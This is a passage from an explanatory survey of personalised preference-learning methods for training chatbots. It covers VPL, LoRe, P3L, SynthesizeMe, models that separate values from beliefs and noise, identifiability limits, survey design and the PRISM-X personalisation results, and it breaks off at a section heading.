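a_j = Σ_k w_jk × p_k, with every w_jk ≥ 0 and Σ_k w_jk = 1

and a neural network learns how to transform the space so that distances match people's choices. Chen and colleagues call this mixture modelling, but the weights mean something different from the probabilities in a mixture of clusters. A weight of 0.5 on each of two prototypes describes someone halfway between them, whereas a probability of 0.5 for each of two clusters describes someone who belongs to one of them, though the analyst doesn't know which.

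In a second version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so the model can represent a user who wants brief answers about recipes and detailed ones about medicine. For a new user, the developer keeps the network and the prototypes fixed and estimates only the K weights. If the user has not given any answers yet, the developer can start from the average of earlier users' weights. The method cannot represent an ideal point outside the region the prototypes enclose, so it makes evaluators who are more extreme than every prototype look too moderate.

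### Variational preference learning

All these models need the analyst to decide how a person's parameters translate into scores. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, let neural networks learn the translation. Their method, VPL, gives each person a latent vector z, a short list of numbers with no meaning set in advance. The reward model takes z as an additional input, so Bradley–Terry becomes

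P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

A second network, the encoder, infers z from a person's answers. A frozen language model first turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers. The encoder processes each pair of chosen and rejected replies, combines the results across all the pairs the person judged, and outputs a mean and a variance for each element of z. Training draws a z from that distribution and feeds it to the reward model, then adjusts both networks to increase

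E_q[log P(answers | z)] − β × KL(q(z | answers) ‖ Normal(0, I))

where q is the encoder's distribution for z. The first term rewards predicting the person's choices. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises a distribution for z that departs from a standard Normal prior. For one element with mean m and variance s², the penalty is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). It includes the square of the mean, so it pulls people towards the centre much as a Normal population does in partial pooling. The developer sets its strength, β.

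People's values can follow a non-Normal distribution even when the prior on z is Normal, because the reward model learns how to transform z into values. In the earlier example, it could give everyone with a z below 1.28 a value of +1 and everyone above it a value of −1, reproducing the 90–10 per cent split. VPL can therefore represent minorities that a Normal model of the population would blur, provided that the training data contain enough of them.

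A new user answers a few questions, and the encoder returns a distribution for z without further training. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a short survey, and in their language experiments a user answers between two and eight questions. The spread of the distribution also helps the developer choose which questions to ask. A comparison on which everyone agrees gives no information about z, so the system searches for the set of comparisons whose answers would give the most. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

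Poddar and colleagues found that the fitted rewards had very different scales for different values of z, which made it harder to train one system for all users. They therefore replaced each reply's score with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other replies in the data. This average is a Borda count calculated within one person, and it always lies between 0 and 1. It discards some information about how strongly the person feels, as the Borda count does for a population.

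The language experiments used two datasets with constructed users. In one, two users agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but ranked the middle two in opposite orders. In the other, each user judged replies by a single attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty, and the team left out comparisons on which all users agreed. Real people care about several attributes and often agree. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked realistic data from diverse users at scale, so their experiments show that VPL can separate distinct types of user, but not how well it would work for real people.

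### When the latent vector carries no information

The encoder can reduce the KL penalty to zero by giving everyone a standard Normal distribution, whatever they answered. It tends to do this when using z would improve the predictions by less than it would increase the penalty. The reward model then learns to ignore z, a failure called posterior collapse, and VPL becomes a pooled model that only looks personalised.

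Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that VPL's latent vectors for two types of user formed separate groups on a simple dataset about favourite pets but merged into one on more complex data. They suggest this happened because noisy preferences about long texts are hard to compress into a short vector, and because the reward model can already predict many choices from the prompt and replies alone.

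They also devised a test for collapse. For each user, they created an imaginary opposite by swapping the chosen and rejected reply in every comparison. A working encoder should place the two users in different positions. In one successful case, the mean of z changed sign after the swap and the variance stayed the same. In a collapsed case, neither the mean nor the variance changed, so the encoder couldn't distinguish a user from someone who disagreed with them on every comparison.

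Their remedy builds this mirror-image pattern into the training objective by adding a term that penalises the encoder if the two means do not point in opposite directions or the variances differ. Other changes let z have a more complicated distribution and adjust its influence according to how clear the user's preferences seem. Kim and Kim report that the remedy reduces collapse and improves predictions. However, the penalty only ensures that the encoder responds to a complete reversal of someone's answers, and most people who differ from the majority do so on only a few matters.

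Another remedy is to replace the standard Normal prior with one estimated from the population, as an ordinary hierarchical model does. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, study a setting where answers stay on users' own devices and each device has few of them. With so little data, the KL penalty outweighs the evidence and erases individual differences. For each device, Koo and colleagues therefore build a prior from the distributions inferred on other devices,

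p(z) = Σ_j w_j × q_j(z)

where training learns the weights w_j and can favour devices with similar preferences. The result is a mixture that can have several peaks. An additional term pulls each device's z towards one of a fixed number of prototypes and keeps the prototypes far apart. That suits their test data, which set helpfulness against harmlessness. In a population without distinct groups, the same term could create the appearance of them.

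### A shared basis of reward functions

Bose and colleagues' method, LoRe, has no encoder. It starts from a table P with a row for each person, a column for each reply, and that person's score for the reply in each cell. Nobody could fill in such a table, but if people's tastes combine a few common ingredients, it factorises into two much smaller ones:

P = WR

R contains the scores that B basis reward functions give to each reply, and W contains each person's weights on those functions. With 1,000 people, 10,000 replies and five basis functions, P has 10 million cells, while W and R have 55,000 between them. Replies to new prompts wouldn't appear in any table, so LoRe computes the basis scores with a neural network. Person i's score for reply y to prompt x is

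r_i(x, y) = Σ_b w_ib × R_b(x, y), with every w_ib ≥ 0 and Σ_b w_ib = 1

Training fits the basis functions and each person's weights together by minimising the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. It averages the loss within each person before summing across people, so someone who answers 200 questions has no more influence on the basis than someone who answers ten. For a new user, the developer keeps the basis fixed and fits only the B weights. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) similarly adjusts the reward model's parameters for each user by the product of a shared matrix and a personal one.

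LoRe shares information between people through the basis, but has no population distribution for the weights and so doesn't shrink them towards an average. Suppose there are two basis functions, and the first favours the chosen reply by more than the second does in all three of a newcomer's comparisons. The best fit puts all the weight on the first function, though three answers are weak evidence for such an extreme taste. Penalising departures from the average weights would bring the method closer to partial pooling.

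The fixed basis can also fit unusual people poorly. Training yields the few functions that best reduce the total loss, and a taste shared by 1 per cent of people contributes little to that total. If no combination of these functions represents the taste, a newcomer who has it will get a poor fit however many questions they answer. Improving the fit then requires a larger basis or more people like the newcomer in the training data.

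### Arbitrary axes and opposite tastes

It is tempting to label the basis functions, calling one "warmth" and another "brevity". But for any invertible matrix Q, the factors WQ and Q⁻¹R produce exactly the same table as W and R. Suppose a person has weights of 3 on warmth and 1 on brevity, setting aside LoRe's limits on the weights. An analyst could replace these two functions with their sum and their difference, and the person's weights would become 2 and 1:

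3 × warmth + 1 × brevity = 2 × (warmth + brevity) + 1 × (warmth − brevity)

Changing the axes and adjusting each person's weights to match leaves every score and predicted choice the same. The data can therefore determine which differences between people the basis covers, but not which axes describe them, so a weight of 2 on an axis doesn't show that a person holds a particular value to that degree. VPL has the same problem. Its standard Normal prior is the same in every direction, so rotating z and adjusting the networks to match leaves both the prior and the predictions unchanged.

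LoRe's limits on the weights rule out many of these changes but don't always determine the axes. If everyone's weight on the first of two functions lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the analyst can replace the functions with two blends, one for each end of that range, and rescale the weights to run from 0 to 1, again without changing the predictions.

The same limits prevent the model from representing opposite tastes on one axis. If one basis function rewards warmth, a person who finds warmth in a machine creepy needs a negative weight on it, but the lowest weight LoRe allows is zero, which means indifference. Representing both kinds of person requires a second function that rewards coldness, so that people can differ in how they divide their weight between the two. Training can produce such a function, but only if enough people in the data dislike warmth. Because the weights always add up to 1,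 the model also has no separate way to represent a person whose preferences are weaker overall than everyone else's.

### Anonymous answers and written profiles

All the methods so far that find groups or axes in the answers need to know which answers came from the same person. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) propose Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), which doesn't need this information. They work with recordings of simulated driving and robot tasks instead of text. A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and P3L subtracts the numbers for the rejected recording from those for the chosen one. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most.

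PCA can't tell a direction from its opposite, since both account for the same variation. To a user, however, one may mean driving faster and the other driving more slowly. P3L therefore keeps both w and −w as separate directions, which lets it represent opposite tastes with positive weights. A new user judges a few pairs, and each direction gets the weight

k_i = exp(L_i) / Σ_d exp(L_d)

where L_i is the average log-probability of the user's answers if direction i alone determined their preferences. Any number of answers will do, whereas VPL's encoder, according to Kalra and colleagues, needs a fixed number. But because L_i is an average and not a sum, extra answers don't make the weights more decisive. If a user's answers always favour w over −w by the same moderate margin, the weights might be 0.73 and 0.27 after one answer and still 0.73 and 0.27 after a thousand.

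P3L is also limited by its anonymous data. It finds directions in which the chosen and rejected options differ, and some of those may reflect the options more than the people. If the recordings vary widely in speed, speed can become a major direction even if nobody cares about it. The method doesn't estimate how many people hold each combination of preferences, so it has no population distribution for interpreting a newcomer's first answers. Its tests used simulated tasks whose known objectives are much simpler than people's reasons for preferring one text to another.

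Ryan and colleagues replace the vector of numbers with a description in words. Their method, SynthesizeMe, is for users who have made about 5 to 15 comparisons. It shows a language model one of the user's comparisons and prompts it to guess which reply the user preferred and explain why. It discards explanations that led to wrong guesses, repeats the process on random subsets of the comparisons, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other comparisons by the same user. The language model then turns these explanations into a short persona, which helps select the most informative examples of the user's past choices. The persona and the examples go into the prompt of the model that judges new replies.

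With so few comparisons, a wrong explanation can easily pass the check. If SynthesizeMe held back four comparisons and tried ten sets of explanations that were no better than coin tosses, there would be a 48 per cent chance that at least one set predicted all four correctly. When given a persona, the language model may also fill gaps with its own assumptions about what such a person wants. Those assumptions take the place of a population distribution, but nobody has estimated them from the evaluators' answers, and they may amount to stereotypes. In one of Ryan and colleagues' tests on PRISM, the examples alone predicted choices better than the persona alone. However, users can read a persona and correct its mistakes, which they can't do with a latent vector.

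## Telling values apart from beliefs and noise

A person's answers depend on their values, on what they believe about the options, and on how consistently they choose. Most of the models described so far treat whatever is stable in those answers as a sign of the person's values. Separating the three influences requires a model that includes all of them and questions that affect each one differently.

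### A joint model

Suppose two evaluators, Ruth and Omar, judge whether a chatbot should recommend a treatment. Both give recovery a value of 10 and the treatment's side effects a value of −4. Ruth believes the treatment works with probability 0.8, so its net utility for her is 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4. Omar believes it works with probability 0.2, so its net utility for him is 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2. They have identical values but will usually give opposite answers.

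A joint model gives each person j a value for recovery r_j, a cost c_j, a belief q_j and a consistency k_j:

P(j recommends the treatment) = σ(k_j × (q_j × r_j − c_j))

A person with a k of 0 answers at random, and a higher k means less choice noise. If k is 1 for both evaluators, Ruth recommends the treatment 98 per cent of the time and Omar 12 per cent.

The population distribution covers all four quantities together:

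(ln r_j, ln c_j, logit q_j, ln k_j) ~ Normal(m, Σ)

The logarithms keep values, costs and consistency positive, and the logit, ln(q / (1 − q)), keeps beliefs between 0 and 1. The covariance matrix Σ allows beliefs and values to be correlated. For example, people who dread side effects may also doubt that the treatment works.

Fitting this model to answers about one treatment doesn't separate beliefs from values, because the answers depend only on the single number k(qr − c). Perhaps Ruth and Omar both think the treatment has an even chance of working, but Ruth values recovery at 16 and Omar values it at 4. Their net utilities are again +4 and −2, so every answer is as probable as before, and asking the same question more times wouldn't help. How the model divides the gap between belief and value then depends on the population distribution. If beliefs about the treatment vary widely in that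 distribution and values for recovery hardly vary, the model will attribute most of the gap between Ruth and Omar to belief.

Other questions can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose Ruth and Omar are told in the survey that the treatment is certain to work. If they differ only in belief, both have a net utility of +6 and almost always recommend it. If they differ only in values, Omar's net utility is 0 and he recommends it half the time.

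An analyst can also state a range of probabilities and see where each person's answer switches. A person is undecided when q × r = c, so they switch at a probability of c / r, which is 0.4 if the benefit of recovery is 10 and the harm of side effects is 4. A less consistent person switches more gradually but at the same point. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses this kind of inference, using someone's yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty to learn how they weigh two types of mistake. For example, a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of illness exceeds 20 per cent regards a missed illness as four times as bad as a needless treatment. The paper finds that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. Almost any doctor would treat a patient who is certainly ill, so only the doubtful cases reveal the threshold.

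This method works only if people accept the stated probability. The PRISM participant who regarded accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda might not accept it. The alternative is to ask people what they believe. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) did this in a study of how people share payoffs. Participants sometimes chose between two ways of paying themselves and another player, and sometimes predicted another player's choice. Their own choices showed that they disliked being ahead of the other player more than being behind, but they expected other people to mind being behind more. An analyst who inferred their expectations from their own choices would have wrongly concluded that they expected others to mind being ahead more.

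The choice of options also affects whether values can be told apart. In the usual version of this game, a player divides a fixed sum. A player who starts with more and gives some away both helps the other person and narrows the gap, so generosity and dislike of inequality produce the same behaviour. Stanley and colleagues drew all the payoffs at random, which separates the two motives. Similarly, if the warm replies in a dataset of chatbot replies are always the long ones, a preference for warmth can't be distinguished from a preference for length.

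### Strength of preference and consistency

Even an analyst who knows everyone's beliefs cannot tell from choices alone whether a person has strong values or chooses consistently. Let w_j be the weight that person j gives to a warm tone, and k_j their consistency. If two replies differ only in tone, the probability of choosing the warm one is σ(k_j × w_j), where σ is the logistic function. A person with a weight of 2 and a consistency of 1 picks the warm reply 88 per cent of the time, as does a person with a weight of 1 and a consistency of 2. More generally, doubling all of a person's weights and halving their consistency leaves the predicted probabilities of their choices unchanged.

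A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would fix it uniquely. Choices identify the product of a person's weights and consistency, but not the two separately. They also identify the ratios between one person's weights, so an analyst can learn that someone cares twice as much about warmth as about brevity. But the analyst can't tell from choices whether that person cares more about warmth than someone else does.

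This confound is harmless when a system serves one person, because rescaling that person's weights doesn't change which reply they prefer. It matters when a developer adds up the utilities of different people. In an earlier example, 60 per cent of evaluators preferred reply A by 3 units and 40 per cent preferred reply B by 10, which gave B the higher average utility. With enough answers from each person, a hierarchical model would show that the minority chooses more predictably. But the answers would look the same if the minority also preferred its reply by 3 units and was 3.3 times as consistent. A would then have the higher average utility, by 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3, or 0.6.

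A hierarchical model will still produce an answer, but the answer comes from its assumptions. Suppose that the logarithms of strength and consistency are independent and Normal across people, with variances b² and a². The data reveal the sum of these variances but not how to divide it. For a person whose product of strength and consistency is F times the typical value, the model's central estimate of their strength is

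F^(b² / (a² + b²)) times the typical strength

If F is 4, the person's preferences look four times as strong as usual when the analyst assumes that everyone is equally consistent. They look twice as strong when the analyst assumes that strength and consistency vary equally, and typical when the analyst assumes that only consistency varies. All three assumptions predict the same choices, so testing those predictions can't show which assumption is right.

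Theoretical work often fixes the scale of utility by assumption. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* assumes that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same known consistency. The number of repeats needed to rank options by average utility then grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. Without the shared consistency, more repeats would better estimate how often each person picks an option but would not show how much they care. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), which studies what pairwise questions reveal about a population of voters, gives every voter a weight vector of length 1, which makes everyone's preferences equally strong overall.

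Response times measure a person's preference only relative to that person's own noise. If someone's evidence, noise and decision boundaries were all twice as large, their choices and response times would stay the same. Timing each person individually can reveal how cautious they are, as in the drift-diffusion model of moral dilemmas. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* instead assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, though it acknowledges that some people may be more cautious.

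Economists distinguish between learning a preference, meaning an ordering of the options, and learning the utilities behind it. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, prove that under suitable conditions an experimenter can learn an ordering as precisely as they like from enough choices between pairs, while utilities are harder to identify. Noise doesn't explain the difficulty, because their subjects choose without error. The conditions include agreement that some options are better than others, such as more money being better than less. Without such agreement, as with replies about religion, estimated preferences that fit every answer so far can still be badly wrong about other options.

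### Mistaken and inconsistent agents

The joint model allows for false beliefs and random errors, but people also make systematic errors, such as smoking every day while wishing to quit. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers such errors together with preferences. They applied it to an imaginary agent that walks around a small map of restaurants and may have false beliefs about which are open.

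The agent may also discount delayed rewards hyperbolically. In the simplest version, it divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. It then takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because 110 / 2 is 55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because 110 / 32 is more than 100 / 31. On day 30, it changes its mind and takes the $100. A naive agent doesn't foresee these reversals, while a sophisticated one plans around them.

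On one map, the short route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. A naive agent that prefers the café takes this route and gives in when it reaches the shop. A sophisticated agent with the same preferences takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. Given a few such walks, the model calculates a joint posterior for the agent's utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise.

In the most informative test, the agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points.

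The test shows that a model can reasonably infer a preference for the option someone chooses less often. The human judgments support this only weakly, because their margin of error includes an even split. The result also depends on the priors, and the probability rose above 0.59 when Evans and colleagues gave high noise levels a lower prior probability. More fundamentally, the model assumes that the agent's preferences are the ones it has before discounting, which makes the pull of the doughnuts a bias. One could instead argue that the agent finds out what it really wants when it reaches the shop, and the record of its walks can't show which interpretation is right.

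### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this problem affects every attempt to infer values from behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function R, for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

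For every possible reward function, some planner fits. It can simply ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Even perfect knowledge of how someone would act in every situation therefore rules out no account of what they want. Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and find that some very short ones are useless:

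- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always fails.

Each of these explanations is little longer than a description of the behaviour. Any other explanation also has to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include facts about human error. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments that sensible explanations are longer, and present this as a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

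Even a sensible explanation has a mirror image, in which the person wants the reverse and plans in reverse, and writing it down takes only two minus signs. In the joint model, this means changing the signs of r, c and k. Ruth would then dislike recovery, enjoy side effects and tend to pick whatever she wanted least, but every predicted answer would stay the same. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this conclusion by assuming that people are more likely to choose what they prefer. The assumption is sensible, but people's choices alone can't confirm it.

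The assumption needed to exclude the mirror image is arguably easy to accept, since nobody would take the mirror image seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann largely agree. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and often reach the same conclusion, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will suffice. But excluding the mirror image doesn't settle harder cases, including whether the imaginary agent really prefers the café.

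*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* describes a setting in which an analyst can identify someone's exact trade-off between two types of mistake even if the person doesn't decide optimally. The analyst still needs some assumption about how people decide, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires, but that assumption can be much weaker than perfect rationality when the decisions have a simple structure.

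Another reply relies on prior information. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, a shopper who picks up a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of shoppers want anchovies, the rest want tuna, and 2 per cent of the tuna buyers pick up the wrong can. The probability that Ben wants anchovies is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02), or 85 per cent. If only 1 per cent of shoppers want anchovies, the probability falls to 34 per cent. A hierarchical model can supply such figures, but only if other data show how many people want anchovies and how many misread labels.

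De Font-Reaulx thinks population statistics won't be enough to infer a person's values, because much of what people want depends on circumstances that few others share. He proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that vaccination helps, she probably wants to be vaccinated, even if nobody has seen her make that choice. This makes a person's values easier to predict, but the inference depends more heavily on identifying their beliefs correctly.

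The crucial assumption in a reward model is the formula that links scores to choices. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that the scores correctly represent an evaluator's preferences if the evaluator chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule and there are enough data. If the evaluator follows a different rule, training can produce a badly tuned chatbot. The paper suggests that a population of evaluators with diverse views could cause this failure.

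### What an even split can mean

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what an analyst can learn about disagreement without assuming a formula for scores. They consider one comparison at a time and allow a person's real response to be A, B or neither (a tie, a refusal or options the person can't compare). If the survey forces a choice, they assume that a person with no preference picks A or B with equal probability.

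Suppose that anonymous evaluators split evenly between A and B. Everyone might be wavering between the two, the population might contain two firm camps of equal size, or nobody might have a preference. The anonymous answers look the same in all three cases, and no test based on them can guarantee to do better than a coin toss at telling any two apart. More informative questions would give different results:

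| Population | Choose A when forced | Contradict themselves when asked twice | Choose "neither" when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A survey needs both repeated questions and an option to abstain to distinguish among firm disagreement, wavering and indifference in a population. Researchers can't tell wavering from indifference if respondents have no option to abstain, or from firm disagreement if each question is asked only once.

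These differences can be measured by scoring each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. Let m be one person's average score over many repetitions of the question. The mean of m across people is μ, the overall direction of preference. The variance of m across people is τ, the stable part of the disagreement. τ is 0 if everyone has the same m, and 1 if half the population always chooses A and the other half always chooses B. The share of "neither" responses is α.

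Forced anonymous choices identify only μ. If 70 per cent of answers favour A, then μ is 0.70 − 0.30, or 0.4. The stable component τ could still be anything from 0 to 0.84, and α anything from 0 to 0.6.

Repeated questions identify τ. Two different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²) / 2. One person gives two different answers with probability (1 − M) / 2, where M is the average of m² across people. Since τ = M − μ², subtracting one probability from the other gives

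disagreement between people − disagreement within one person = τ / 2

Suppose that two people disagree 42 per cent of the time, and that a person asked twice gives different answers 18 per cent of the time. The gap is 0.24, so τ is 0.48. These figures could come from a population in which 75 per cent of people usually choose A, 25 per cent usually choose B, and everyone gives their usual answer 90 per cent of the time. They could also come from one in which 52 per cent always choose A, 12 per cent always choose B and 36 per cent toss a coin. Asking everyone twice therefore shows how much stable disagreement there is, but not who has a stable preference or how firmly they hold it.

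Saravanan and colleagues propose that developers ask more questions or abstain when α is high, personalise when α is low and τ is high, and treat the disagreement as noise when both are low. In their tests, using anonymous choices alone was little better than guessing which of these responses was right. Only the combination of repeats and abstention reliably identified all three situations.

These tests used synthetic data that the team generated from its own proofs, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show that real people meet its conditions. The most doubtful condition is that a person's repeated answers are independent given their stable tendencies, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it. If memory halved the rate of self-contradiction in the example to 9 per cent, τ would appear to be 0.66 instead of 0.48. Waiting longer before repeating a question reduces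 this problem but gives people's views time to change, as some participants' views did in the kidney studies. The method would then count a real change as noise.

The formal guarantee also requires about 9,100 repeated pairs of answers to classify a single question correctly with 95 per cent confidence when the true values are at least 0.13 from the thresholds. The simulations used at most 64 pairs per question, so this bound is probably very cautious. A hierarchical model could need fewer pairs because it can combine evidence from similar questions, whereas this method treats each question separately.

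Even a perfect estimate of τ doesn't measure disagreement in values. Saravanan and colleagues note that stable differences may come from how people interpret the task or which standard they apply. They may also come from beliefs. In a population split equally between people like Ruth and people like Omar, τ would be 0.74 even though everyone had the same values. A developer who followed the rule would personalise the chatbot's medical recommendations to each user's beliefs about the treatment.

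### Comparing three replies at once

Another way to learn more from each person is to ask about more than two replies at once. Suppose that half of one population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second population each of the six possible rankings is equally common. Both populations split evenly on every pair of replies, so anonymous pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish them, however many are collected. But if people choose their favourite of the three, nobody in the first population picks B, while a third of the second population does.

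Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that in their model, comparisons between two replies can't identify how preferences vary across a population, but richer answers, such as rankings of three replies, can. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes methods that build on this work by inferring hidden types of user and training a separate policy for each. Ranking three replies works partly because it links several comparisons to one person, even if the survey never records who that person is. In Community Alignment, people choose the best of four replies, which has some of the same advantage.

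The results of Chidambaram and colleagues and of Saravanan and colleagues complement each other. Repeated questions show whether people stably disagree on a comparison, and rankings help to show what form the disagreement takes. But Chidambaram and colleagues start from a model in which people's preferences differ. All six rankings would also be equally common if people had no preference and ranked the replies at random.

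An analyst who has only anonymous comparisons can make up for the missing information with stronger assumptions. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) considers two. One is the Plackett–Luce model, in which each option has a strength and a person fills a ranking one place at a time, choosing among the remaining options with probability proportional to their strength. The other is that preferences are single-peaked, so the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. If either assumption holds, pairwise comparisons are enough to recover more detailed measures of disagreement.

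However, the two assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same answers. Suppose again that A, B and C split evenly in every pair. Under Plackett–Luce, the three options must be equally strong, so all six rankings are equally common. If preferences are single-peaked along the line A, B, C, nobody ranks B last, so half the population must rank the options A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. The comparisons can't show which conclusion is right, so the analyst needs some other reason to believe the assumption, such as knowing that the replies run from left to right on a political scale.

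### What a survey should ask

A survey designed to separate values from beliefs and noise would ask more than which reply is better. For the treatment example, it might include these questions:

| Question | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Which reply is better, or is it neither? If neither, why? | Preference from indifference, refusal and confusion |
| The same question some days later, with the replies in a new order | Stable disagreement from choice noise |
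| How likely do you think the treatment is to work? | Belief from value |
| Suppose it works for 4 patients in 10. Should the chatbot recommend it? What about 2 in 10, or 8 in 10? | The trade-off between recovery and side effects from beliefs about this treatment |
| How would you rank these three replies? | Opposed groups from scattered tastes |
| What were you judging the replies on? | Values from different readings of the task |

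The answer "neither" needs a follow-up question because someone who finds two replies equally good may want something quite different from someone who objects to both. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model to include ties, so a developer can use them in a reward model instead of discarding them or forcing a winner.

Stated beliefs should be interpreted with some caution, because people may adjust them to fit their values. Someone who objects to a treatment on religious grounds may also say that it doesn't work. If that person still opposes the treatment when told to assume, in a survey, that it works for everyone, the belief that it doesn't work was probably not the main reason.

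None of these questions measures how strong one person's preferences are relative to another's. A survey can use a common measure, such as how many minutes people would wait for a better reply, but a minute matters more to some people than to others. An analyst who compares strengths should therefore state the assumption that makes the comparison possible and check whether the result changes under a different one.

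Asking everyone all of this would be expensive, and people who answer the same questions repeatedly may get tired or careless. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting ordinary comparisons from most evaluators and repeats from a smaller group. The same approach could work for beliefs. If a random subset of evaluators also stated how likely they thought the treatment was to work, a joint model could estimate how beliefs relate to answers and apply the result to everyone else. When an evaluator rejected the treatment without giving a reason, the model could then estimate the probability that they did so because of a belief, and the developer could use that probability to decide whether to ask a follow-up question.

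## Whether individual terms improve predictions

Asking people repeated questions costs money, and a model with individual terms is harder to build than a pooled one. Individual terms are worth adding only if they help predict what each person will prefer. Testing this requires comparing the individual model with a pooled model trained on the same answers. An individual model can beat an off-the-shelf chatbot just because its training data came from a more suitable population, even if its individual terms contributed nothing.

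### Returning to PRISM's participants

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues made this comparison with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated replies for PRISM in 2023. The participants returned in September 2025 and judged four versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight language model, without knowing which was which. The generic version had no training on PRISM. The team made the pooled version by training the generic one on everyone's PRISM preferences with direct preference optimisation. The prompted version received a written description of the participant, based on either demographics alone or a summary of that person's PRISM data.

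The personalised version learned from the same preferences as the pooled one but also had a term for each person. This term consists of ten "soft tokens", lists of numbers that go in front of the user's message:

e_i = Σ_k w_ik × V_k

Everyone shares the components V_k, but each person i has their own weights w_ik. Half of the training objective uses the person's own term and half uses a generic term that also serves new users, though the developer can change this balance. The shared components resemble LoRe's shared basis of reward functions, but this method changes the chatbot's replies directly instead of scoring them.

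Each participant completed four trials: one on any subject, one on their values, one on a local controversy and one on their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. They sent an opening message to all four models and picked their favourite reply. They then talked with the models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating the conversations.

| Model | Favourite first reply | Rating of the conversation, compared with the generic model |
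|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 |

The personalised and pooled models, both trained on PRISM, clearly beat the generic one, but the gap between them was small. For first replies, it fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.054). After the full conversations, participants ranked the two models first about equally often. Only their ratings differed significantly, by 1.46 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the personalised model than for the generic one, and 33 cents more for the pooled model. By either measure, the pooled model had about three-quarters of the personalised model's advantage over the generic one.

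Inconsistent answers are a more plausible reason than changing tastes for why the individual terms added so little. A participant's ratings and ranking pointed to the same favourite only 68.8 per cent of the time, so even a perfect model of someone's tastes would often fail to predict their choice. Changing tastes probably don't explain the result, because when participants in the same trial were shown the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

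The prompted model's poor result is weak evidence about written profiles in general, because Kirk and colleagues used fairly small models and didn't optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with leading models.

### Length and flattery

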